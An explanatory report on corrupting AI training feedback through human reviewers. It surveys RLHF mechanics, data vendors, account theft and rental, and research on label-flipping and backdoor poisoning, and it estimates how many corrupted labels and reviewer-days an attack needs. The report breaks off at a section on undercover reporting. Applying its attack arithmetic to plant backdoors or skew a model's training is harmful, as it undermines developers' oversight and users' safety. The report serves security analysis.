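# Corrupting AI training feedback through reviewers: compromised accounts, bribery and ambiguous guidelines

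## How reviewers' judgments become training feedback

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to compare, score and criticise what their models write. These reviewers (also called raters, annotators, labelers, evaluators or taskers) read a request and two or more candidate answers, then record which answer is best. The company then trains the model to produce more of what the reviewers preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is a large part of why a chatbot answers questions helpfully, while the raw model underneath only continues text.

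Anyone who controls some of the reviewers' judgments has some influence over what the model learns. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately corrupting training data. An attacker can try to poison a model through its reviewers by taking over or renting their accounts, bribing them, or exploiting vague instructions. How much these attacks affect the finished model depends on how the judgments are processed and used in training.

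### One judgment, from prompt to record

The best public view of that path comes from a leak reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media. It describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and judge the chatbot's replies. A reviewer opens a dashboard, picks a task, and only then sees the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier conversations above it. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter that removes personal information, but admits that the filter misses some. The reviewer reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses.

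Written review guidelines define a good response. According to one of the Lily guides, a response should be accurate and helpful, and its style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other rules are more concrete. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes the 404 Media reporting, reviewers look for condescension, emojis, flattery and "AI-speak". They also mark down any reply in which the chatbot poses as a person, such as "as a chef, I like to...", but accept "I found some information". Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, which suggests that other teams do.

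Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks for an opinion. Output A compliments the letter and points out two weak paragraphs, while output B only calls it excellent. The guidelines discourage flattery, so a reviewer who follows them picks A.

On many projects, someone else then reviews the work. Contractors' material for one OpenAI project goes through two reviews at Handshake, a company that recruits reviewers, and a third at OpenAI, according to a Business Insider article that Business News Orange County (2026) reposted.

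OpenAI has not made public how it turns Lily's ratings into training data. The standard method reduces ratings to preference labels, each recording that a reviewer judged output A better than output B for a given prompt. If the reviewer rated several outputs, each pair can yield a label, so four outputs give up to six labels. A label flip reverses the order to B over A, and the record alone doesn't show that it was flipped.

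### From labels to a changed model

To learn from such records, developers need a rule that connects choices to quality. They mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. Every output gets a score r, and the scores determine how likely a reviewer is to prefer one output to another:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability.

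The developer estimates the scores by fitting a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. For each preference label, the fitting procedure computes the probability that the formula assigns to the reviewer's actual choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. Formally, it minimises the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the labels.

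The size of each adjustment depends on how unexpected the label was. If the reward model already scores A three points above B, another label for A widens the gap with an adjustment of relative size 0.05, while a label for B narrows it with one of about 0.95, roughly twenty times as large. With many labels on the same kind of comparison, these adjustments balance when the formula's probability for A equals the share of reviewers who chose A. If 80 of 100 reviewers choose A, the gap settles at log(80/20), or 1.39. The formula doesn't account for who the reviewers were or why they chose A, so a bribed reviewer's label counts as much as an expert's carefully considered one unless the developer weights or filters the labels beforehand.

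The reward model can now score outputs that no human has seen, and the developer uses it to train the chatbot. The chatbot generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever odd text happens to get a high score, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of that compromise has a simple form, which follows from an equation that Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use in their work on corrupted labels:

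new probability of an output ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the chatbot stays to the original model and the less the scores affect it. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and the score gap is the 1.39 from above. With β = 1, the trained model writes A four times as often as B, which matches the reviewers' 80–20 split. With β = 0.5, the ratio is 16 to 1, and with β = 0.1 it passes a million to one. Actual training only approximates these figures, but a low β still makes the model almost always write the answer that a majority of reviewers preferred.

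This matters most when reviewers are almost evenly split. If 55 of 100 reviewers prefer A and β is 0.1, the trained model produces A about seven times as often as B. If ten of those 55 reviewers switch to B, the ratio reverses.

The model's original probability of writing an output also limits what labels can do. Training multiplies that probability by a factor that depends on the output's score, so an output the model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is extremely high. Reviewers who only compare outputs can promote or suppress what the model already writes occasionally, but they cannot easily make it write something entirely new.

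Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula above to express an output's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the original, plus a term that cancels when comparing two outputs for the same prompt. Substituting this score into the Bradley–Terry model lets the developer train the chatbot directly on the preference labels. A corrupted label then affects the chatbot itself, and the developer has no separate reward model to inspect for damage.

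### Who employs the reviewers

OpenAI recruits most of these people through data vendors, companies that find, hire and manage reviewers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report on better-paid work of this kind, lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the vendors. There can be more than one company between the developer and the reviewer. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes reporting on thousands of workers who rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, which belongs to the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Google also uses Accenture and previously used Appen. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it too relies on human review.

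The business has grown very quickly. Mercor, founded in 2023, has more than five million experts in its network, according to its co-founder Foody in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (2026) reported that its annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. The customers are few and large. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that about 91% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. When The Information, which published that story, looked at the finances of Handshake, a company that began as a job site for graduates, Handshake was taking in nearly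 $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

Contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. On $2 billion a year, that comes to between $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion. At $50 an hour, roughly the reported rate for Project Lily, this pays for 24 to 28 million hours, or the full-time work of 12,000 to 14,000 people. This is a rough calculation, and the number of people involved is higher because many contractors work part-time. Still, most of the five million people in the network can be doing very little paid work at any one time. A vendor of this kind therefore has far more accounts to secure than active reviewers.

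Individual projects are smaller. About 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers work on Project Stagecraft, an OpenAI project at Handshake, according to Digital Today, which cited Business Insider. According to an internal document cited in a second investigation, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Stagecraft freelancers invent a professional role from their own experience, write a realistic request for it and specify the deliverables, rather than comparing outputs. Data vendors' revenue therefore reflects all human work on training data, not only preference labels, and nobody outside the companies can say what share those labels make up.

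Reviewers' pay ranges from ordinary to very high. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

### AI graders

A second AI model, called the grader, does a growing part of the judging in place of humans. An expert first writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria for a good answer to a particular task. The grader then checks each output against the rubric, and the resulting score replaces the reward model's. For the cover letter, a rubric might include "identifies the unsupported claim in paragraph two" and "does not praise the letter without giving a reason".

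The large developers do not publish what share of judging they leave to AI graders, and the commercial evidence from 2026 is indirect. SiliconANGLE reported that Mercor builds a custom benchmark from each enterprise customer's own standards, which is then the starting point for further training. Mercor also bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated office software where AI agents practise and where automatic checks can do much of the scoring. Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, but did not say how much of that is grading. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it intended the first draft of its *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, as guidelines for the people producing RLHF data, and that it was already working on ways for models to learn from the document directly.

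Vendors' revenue rose steeply over the same period, so AI graders have not eliminated the human work. They have probably shifted some of it from judging outputs to writing the grading criteria. A dishonest rubric author can corrupt more feedback than a dishonest reviewer who compares outputs one at a time, because every grade that depends on the rubric is affected. But colleagues can read and question a rubric, and a bad criterion is much easier to spot than a few hundred bad judgments scattered through a dataset.

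Some reviewers also use AI to grade without the developer's consent, so some of the human judgments the developer pays for come from another AI model. One contractor told Cox they had seen people use AI for the work "all the time", though the rules forbid it and vendors dismiss people for it. Mercor said it removes anyone it catches.

### Where an attacker can get in

Follow the cover-letter judgment back from the trained model and there are three places where somebody could have tampered with it.

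The developer sees a login that belongs to a vetted reviewer. The vendor may have checked that reviewer's name, degree and passport at sign-up, but neither company necessarily knows who is using the account now. A thief, a relative or someone renting the account can be doing the work, and the preference label will look the same.

A reviewer's motives can also corrupt the feedback. A reviewer with real credentials and a good record may choose B because somebody is paying for it or because the reviewer has a grievance. Identity checks don't help, since the reviewer is who they claim to be.

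The last route is through ambiguous guidelines, which an attacker can exploit without breaking any rule. Lily's reviewers work from instructions that "constantly shift and frequently clash", according to Tech Times's summary of one reviewer's complaint to 404 Media. If the instructions ask for an "appropriately warm" answer, a reviewer who favors output B, the flattering one, can pick it and argue that it is the better answer to a nervous job applicant.

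Vague guidelines also make the attack easier, because they produce close votes. If honest reviewers prefer A by 80 to 20, an attacker must replace about 38 of every 100 reviewers with people who always choose B to produce a tie. If unclear instructions narrow the honest split to 55 to 45, the attacker needs to replace only 9 or 10. This arithmetic treats one kind of comparison in isolation. A real reward model generalizes from one kind of prompt to another, so it would take experiments to find out how many corrupted labels are needed to change it.

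*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard taxonomy of such attacks. It classifies data poisoning as a training-time attack, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, and calls the capability this requires training data control. For generative AI, it places data poisoning under supply-chain attacks and lists RLHF among the exposed stages because developers may deliberately gather its data from many people. Possible results include targeted poisoning, which changes the model's behaviour on particular queries, and backdoors, which corrupt its behaviour only when a chosen phrase or topic is present.

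Reviewers fit this taxonomy a little awkwardly. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around an AI system to traditional cybersecurity, so the theft of a reviewer's account and the false labels the thief enters belong to different fields. In a company, different teams may well handle the two problems. The taxonomy also separates attackers who control a dataset's labels from those who control only its samples. A Lily reviewer controls only the labels, because OpenAI's users write the prompts and ChatGPT writes the outputs. A Stagecraft contractor writes the prompts, which makes it easier to plant a backdoor because the usual technique requires the attacker's chosen phrase to be in the training text.

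### Attack, carelessness and honest disagreement

Most bad labels arise without an attack. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training among the causes, and give the example of an untrained reviewer who approves of a household robot that finishes its task quickly but might damage the furniture. Time pressure causes more errors. Casilli quotes reporting on Google raters, one of whom had dozens of tasks to complete each day, with ten minutes for each. Some labels that look wrong reflect a real difference of opinion about what a good answer is. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary from their taxonomy.

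Intention separates these cases, and a preference label does not record intention. In the mass, though, they affect a reward model differently. Take the 100 reviewers who split 80 to 20 in favour of output A, and let ten of them, a representative sample, change their behaviour:

| What the ten reviewers do | Expected votes for A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, like the rest | 80 | 1.39 |
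| Choose at random | 77 | 1.21 |
| Always choose B | 72 | 0.94 |

Random choices waste money and shrink the gap, but they can never put B ahead, however many people make them. Deliberate choices all push in the same direction. In this example they do more than twice as much damage per person, and enough of them can reverse the order. Real carelessness is rarely completely random, though. A tired reviewer may favour the longer answer or the one on the left, and if many tired reviewers share that habit, it skews the results in one direction, just as an attack does. Honest disagreement has the same effect when a whole group reads an ambiguous rule the same way.

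A defender can therefore learn almost nothing from a single odd label. It is more useful to check whether one reviewer's unusual choices all favour the same kind of output, whether those choices cluster on one topic, and whether other accounts make the same ones.

The same reviewer can fall into more than one category. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose at random, without paying attention to the results, and sometimes picked the worst output to sabotage the training. The account is anonymous and involves no outside organiser or measured effect on any model. The contractor was unsure that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

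## How many corrupted labels it takes to change a model

Since 2023, researchers have tested the effect of sabotaged labels by corrupting part of a public preference dataset, training a small open model on it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They have corrupted between 0.01% and 50% of the comparisons. The share needed for a clear effect varies widely, partly because the experiments give the attacker different powers. Some attackers can only reverse labels, while others can also write the prompts, supply the outputs or search the whole dataset for the most useful comparisons to corrupt. All of this work consists of laboratory experiments and calculations, and none of it used a company's working reviewers.

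### A backdoor planted by reviewers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assumed the attacker was an ordinary reviewer. They used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which the person who wrote each prompt also judged its two outputs. The attacker writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret trigger phrase and marks the more harmful output as better. The resulting backdoor should make the model comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present.

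To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr altered a random part of the dataset and trained reward models on it. They built these from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Before any poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer output higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered that figure to about 43% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%, and poisoning more had little further effect. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary pairs would see nothing wrong.

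Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took far more corrupted labels. When Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots of both sizes against the poisoned reward models, the backdoor appeared only once the poisoning rate reached 5%. The attacker cannot directly control this second stage, because the chatbot writes its own outputs and the reward model scores them. The chatbot can learn the harmful behaviour only if it happens to write something harmful after the trigger and gets a high score for it. A higher poisoning rate helps the attacker by making the reward model's wrong scores more extreme and by putting the trigger in more of the training prompts. The trigger appears in more prompts only if the developer reuses the reviewers' prompts for reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels.

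Two changes lowered the threshold to 3%: running the reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, and poisoning only conversations about murder. The murder-only backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

### Choosing which labels to reverse

Many reviewers cannot write prompts, so *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) limits its attacker to changing labels. The attacker wants to make the model write longer answers, which raises costs because companies usually charge by the amount of text. The attack method, RankPoison, searches the whole dataset for comparisons where reversing the label would reward length while disturbing the safety ranking as little as possible.

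They flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and used the altered dataset to train LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model. In 73% of tests, the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than a model trained on the clean data. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The share of harmful answers rose only slightly, from 7.4% to 9.9%.

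Wang and colleagues also tried flipping 5% of the labels at random among the comparisons where the longer output had lost. Dishonest reviewers could do something close to this without access to the whole dataset, since anyone doing a comparison can see which output is longer. Answers grew to 74 tokens, an increase a little under half of RankPoison's. The share of harmful answers nearly doubled, to 13.7%, which left more damage for a safety test to detect than RankPoison did.

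Simple habits of style seem easy to change. By flipping another 5% of labels, Wang and colleagues raised the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

The choice of comparisons matters even more in DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted a similar backdoor in three open 7-billion-parameter models, using the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. When they picked comparisons at random, they had to corrupt 4–5% of the dataset. When they used a copy of the model trained on clean data to find the most influential comparisons, 0.5% was enough. Rando and Tramèr, who trained a separate reward model, had found that picking the most harmful conversations made almost no difference.

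The 0.5% figure depends on long training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, the carefully chosen 0.5% produced a rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 from a random 0.5%. After five passes, the rating reached 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 from a random 4%. The attacker also needs to choose the comparisons using the right model. Of the models tested, Mistral and Gemma had only 22% of their most influential comparisons in common, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

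Without a trigger, the attack was much weaker. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Making answers longer took only 5%, and the attackers' different goals probably explain the gap. Pathmanathan and colleagues wanted a generally harmful model, so nearly every honest label in a dataset about harmlessness trained the model in the opposite direction. Honest reviewers in the length experiment were judging safety and had no strong view on length. A small group may be able to add a preference that the other reviewers don't care about, but it will struggle to reverse one that they do care about.

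### The fewest flips that would work

Two mathematical papers ask how far a perfectly informed attacker could reduce the number of flips. Both start from a property of simple reward models. Such a model represents each output as a list of numerical features and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. For comparison i, let d_i be the difference between the features of A and B, let y_i be the share of reviewers who chose A, and let p_i be the probability that the fitted model gives to that choice. Fitting stops when

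Σ (y_i − p_i) d_i = 0

The labels affect this condition only through the sum of y_i d_i, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. When a dataset has far more comparisons than features, many sets of labels can reach a given sum, and the attacker can look for the one that requires the fewest flips.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a method for reducing the number of flipped labels in an existing attack. The attacker can change only labels but sees all of them. Starting from RankPoison's 5%, the method removed 20–30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, 8–13% on one of 73,907, and none on one of 3,820. On the largest dataset, the reduced attack made the smallest model's answers only 27% longer, compared with 55% for the full attack.

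A similar rule holds for a simplified form of DPO, as Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, showed. "Offline" means that the developer trains on a fixed dataset collected in advance. Each flip changes the gradient, the combined push that the data exerts on the model during training, by a fixed amount. The attacker has to find flips whose changes add up to the right total, and this gives a minimum:

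number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

In this formula, g is the push that the honest data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants, ‖g‖ is the size of that push, and β is again the strength of the penalty. The attack takes more flips when the honest data pushes the model harder away from that behavior. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack limited to a given number of flips can succeed.

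The experiments were very small. They planted 7 flipped labels among 50 real comparisons from Reddit discussions, and 10 among 401. The algorithms could recover the flips, at least in favourable conditions, and retraining on the recovered flips moved the simple model towards the target. This is evidence that a fully informed attacker can calculate an efficient attack, but it doesn't show that ten flips would change a chatbot.

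### Supplying the outputs as well

Reviewers who write or edit answers have more power than those who compare them. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who adds complete comparisons to a dataset. Another AI model wrote some of the answers in these comparisons to praise or criticise a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The attacker added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to one dataset and 2,000 (4.6%) to another.

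Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model. In each round, it wrote 32 outputs per prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of the answers mentioned the target in the intended tone and the share was rising. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. When the goal was praise, 10 of 12 models mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of their answers, often where it had nothing to do with the question. Developers would notice a chatbot that mentions Coca-Cola in almost every reply, so a real attacker would have to aim for a subtler effect.

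Part of this effect arose because the poisoned answers were also among the examples that the model learned to imitate before the reward model came into use. People who only compare outputs can't influence the model this way. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its outputs. That fits the formula for the trained model, in which a high score multiplies an output's existing probability.

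Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of models in *PoisonBench*. They used DPO to train 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added an ordinary sentence to the poisoned prompts as a trigger. In one attack, they rewrote the winning output in 3% of the comparisons to mention a target such as Tesla. Averaged over four targets, mentions after the trigger rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. A second attack only reversed labels, in 5% of the comparisons. With the trigger present, it cut measured helpfulness by 21–58%, depending on the model, but honesty by at most 12%.

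Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and found a log-linear relation: the logarithm of the effect rises in a straight line with the rate. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Tesla, they fitted

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r the poisoning rate. If the logarithm is the natural one, which fits their separate measurement at 3%, the formula gives these values:

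| Poisoning rate | Predicted frequency of "Tesla" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. Under Fu and colleagues' formula, the frequency in this case barely changes below 1%, and most of the change comes between 3% and 5%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. However, the curve doesn't hold for every trigger phrase. At the same 3% rate, a different phrase raised the result for this model from about 6% to 97%.

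### What reviewers and insiders could do

In the table below, the second column matches each kind of control to the people who would have it in practice.

| What the attacker controls | Who has this control | What it achieved in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on assigned comparisons | A reviewer who only compares outputs | Moderately longer answers at 5% (Wang and colleagues, random flips) |
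| Prompt and label together | A reviewer who writes prompts and judges the outputs | Corrupted reward model at 0.5%, backdoored chatbot at 3–5% (Rando and Tramèr) |
| Any label in the dataset | A vendor insider, or whoever runs the reviewing platform | Much longer answers at 5% (Wang and colleagues), or at 3.5–4.6% with some loss of effect (Kusaka and colleagues) |
| Any prompt and label, plus a copy of the model | An insider at the developer | Backdoored chatbot at 0.5% with long training (Pathmanathan and colleagues) |
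| Complete comparisons, including the outputs | A reviewer who writes answers, or a supplier of finished datasets | Chosen targets promoted at 1–4.6% (Baumgärtner and colleagues) and 3% (Fu and colleagues) |

A group of reviewers has the same kind of control as one reviewer, but over more labels. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiment does only what a single reviewer on the Anthropic project could have done, but one person is unlikely to label 5% of a large dataset.

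A reviewer on either of the two leaked OpenAI projects could not do both jobs, since Lily's reviewers do not write prompts and Stagecraft's do not compare outputs. To plant the same backdoor, an attacker would need a person in each role working on the same items. Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting the two jobs to make the process more robust.

A vendor insider may be able to read every comparison on a project and change labels after honest reviewers have submitted them. No check on the reviewers would reveal this, because the labels they submitted were sound. The 0.5% attack on DPO requires access to the developer's model, which the insider usually lacks. RankPoison requires less access, since Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the developer's reward model with a publicly available safety model.

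### The work in reviewer-days

Corrupting 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would take 500 bad labels. A reviewer who completes 40 comparisons a day, or one every 12 minutes, could supply them in 12.5 working days. Corrupting 5% would take 5,000 bad labels, which the same reviewer could supply in 125 working days, or about six months. A group of 25 reviewers working at that rate could do it in a week.

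The developer's schedule also limits a lone attacker. The whole dataset takes 2,500 days of work, so 100 reviewers would finish it in five weeks. If they share the work equally, the poisoning rate equals the share of reviewers the attacker controls. Reaching 5% would then take five reviewers, or 500 on a project with ten thousand contractors.

This assumes that every label the attacker submits is useful. Reviewers who write their own prompts can make sure of that, but those who only compare outputs have to take the tasks they get. If one comparison in five is relevant to the attacker's goal, 5,000 useful flips take 625 days.

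Overlapping reviews, where several people judge the same comparison, raise the cost further. Suppose that three reviewers judge each one and the majority decides. If the attacker controls a share p of the reviewers, the platform assigns work at random and the honest reviewers agree, the attacker wins a comparison only when at least two of the three reviewers are dishonest. The probability of this is

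3p² − 2p³

An attacker who controls 5% of the reviewers corrupts only 0.7% of the final labels. To corrupt 5% of the labels, the attacker needs 13.5% of the reviewers, who now have three times as many judgments to make. The next table gives the attacker's working days for each review method.

| Reviews per comparison | To corrupt 0.5% | To corrupt 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12.5 days | 125 days |
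| Three, all kept as separate labels | 37.5 days | 375 days |
| Three, majority decides | about 310 days | about 1,015 days |

With majority voting, the 5% attack takes about eight times as much effort and the 0.5% attack about 25 times as much, while the developer pays three times as much for reviews. This protection depends on assigning reviewers to comparisons at random. If the attacker can get two accounts onto each chosen comparison, the 5% attack takes only 250 days.

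Majority voting also protects less when honest reviewers disagree. Suppose 55% of them would choose A and 45% would choose B. Three honest reviewers would then return a majority for B about 43% of the time, and replacing one of them with someone who always votes for B raises this to about 70%. If the honest split is 95 to 5, the same replacement raises it from under 1% to about 10%. An insider who edits the final labels bypasses the vote.

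### A share of the data or a fixed number?

These calculations assume that the attacker must corrupt a certain share of the dataset. If a fixed number of examples were enough, a larger dataset would offer no extra protection.

Experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as models and their training data grow. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

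None of the preference-label experiments described here held the number of poisoned comparisons constant while increasing the number of honest ones. The closest evidence comes from Rando and Tramèr, who found that two rounds of reinforcement learning at a 3% poisoning rate produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though training included more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples. But the second round repeated the same examples, both honest and poisoned, so the dataset itself did not grow.

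Baumgärtner and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their attack succeeded in most cases with 2,000 poisoned comparisons in a dataset of 44,000 and with 3,500 in one of 349,000. The second dataset was about eight times as large but had less than twice as many poisoned comparisons. However, the two datasets covered different tasks, and the attack was somewhat less reliable on the larger one.

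For attacks that only flip labels, the mathematics suggests that the share of labels flipped matters more than the number. In Yang and colleagues' formula for the minimum number of flips, g is the sum of the push from every honest comparison. Doubling a dataset with more data of the same kind roughly doubles g, and with it the number of flips required. Kusaka and colleagues' experiments fit this loosely. For the smallest model, their trimmed attack used about 3,200 flips on the dataset of 73,907 comparisons and about 5,600 on the one of 160,800, so the number of flips grew not quite in proportion to the dataset.

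The theory is less clear when the attacker can add new comparisons. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who knows the training method and the clean data, and designs new comparisons to teach the model a chosen behaviour. They proved that the attacker can succeed with a number of new comparisons that grows with the clean dataset. However, their lower limit on the number needed for DPO falls as the clean dataset grows, until it no longer rules out any number. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker needs a number proportional to the dataset, but the DPO result doesn't support a claim that strong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes training methods that tolerate flips, describes the result more cautiously, as showing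 that a large poisoned set "may be needed".

A trigger could explain why the evidence is mixed. Honest reviewers never use the attacker's secret phrase, so no honest label contradicts what the poisoned examples teach about it, and adding more honest data may not help much. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar comparisons contradict the attacker's, so the share of corrupted labels should decide the outcome. This is an inference from how the fitting works, and no experiment that varies the size of the dataset has yet shown it. Even with a trigger, the share may still matter during reinforcement learning, because it determines how often the model practises on triggered prompts.

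The work needed for an attack would depend heavily on whether it takes a fixed number of corrupted labels or a fixed share of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived reinforcement learning with about 2,100 poisoned comparisons, or 53 days of work. If a fixed number is enough, 53 days would be enough for a dataset of any size. If a fixed share is needed, a dataset of one million comparisons would require 1,250 days.

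### From small open models to production systems

Larger models were not reliably harder to corrupt in these experiments, which tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. These trends conflict, so there is no basis for predicting how a much larger model would respond.

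The chatbots were also crude by current standards. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model output "Sorry, what?" when asked whether to run over someone blocking the car. They describe their training process as brittle and say it sometimes ended in useless text. The experiments are better evidence about how poisoning works, such as the gap between corrupting a reward model and corrupting a chatbot, than about the exact percentage of corrupted labels that would affect a commercial product.

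Production systems are in some ways harder to poison than the systems in the experiments. The experiments generally assume that nobody checks the labels, whereas material for at least one OpenAI project goes through three reviews. Developers also use AI graders for part of the judging, so 5% of the preference labels may be a much smaller share of all the feedback that shapes the model. Training settings could help the attacker, because Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning works better when β is low and training is long, but outsiders don't know which settings the large developers use.

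The effect of corrupted labels may also depend on when labels are collected. Most of the experiments train once on a fixed dataset. If a developer instead collects new judgments on the latest version of the model, honest reviewers can mark down whatever the last round of poisoning produced. They would probably notice if answers had become longer or more flattering, but they would be much less likely to notice a backdoor, since they would have to type the trigger phrase by chance.

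## Stolen, sold and rented reviewer accounts

An attacker would need about 500 accounts to supply 5% of the labels on a project with ten thousand reviewers. A person who applies openly gets one account, in their real name, so anyone who wants more accounts or wants to stay anonymous has to work under other people's names. Journalists have documented a trade in such accounts, but they have found nobody using it to poison a model.

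### Four ways to work under another name

An outsider can steal a reviewer account, open one with someone else's identity, buy one, or work under one whose owner takes a share of the pay.

A vendor collects plenty of information at sign-up that could later expose the switch. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation of this trade, describes the process at Outlier, a data vendor owned by Scale AI. New workers give their name, address and phone number, provide identity and tax documents, and set up a payment method. Outlier also gets information from login providers, screening companies and payment processors, according to the data-removal company DeleteMe. The table below shows what this probably means for each kind of account, inferred from how the accounts work.

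| How the outsider gets in | Who knows | What the outsider can do | What traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals the account | Only the thief, until the owner notices strange work or missing pay | Work until the owner complains or the vendor repeats its identity check | A login from a new device, a sudden change in working style, the owner's complaint |
| Opens it with another person's identity | The outsider, and the named person if they lent their details | Control everything from the first day, including where the pay goes | Devices or payment details in common with other accounts, tax records for someone who did no work |
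| Buys it | Seller and buyer, often a broker too | Whatever the seller could do, except pass a new check of the seller's face | Device, location and payment details that change at about the same time |
| Works on it for a share of the pay | Owner and worker | Record any judgment, while the owner deals with new checks | Logins from two places, a change in working style |

Stolen accounts are the least stable arrangement because the victim has good reason to report the theft. Rentals are more stable because both people lose money if the vendor finds out, and the person whose documents are on file is available for identity checks. When an outsider has used an account from the start under a borrowed identity, the vendor has no earlier behaviour by another person to compare with theirs.

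### What undercover reporters found

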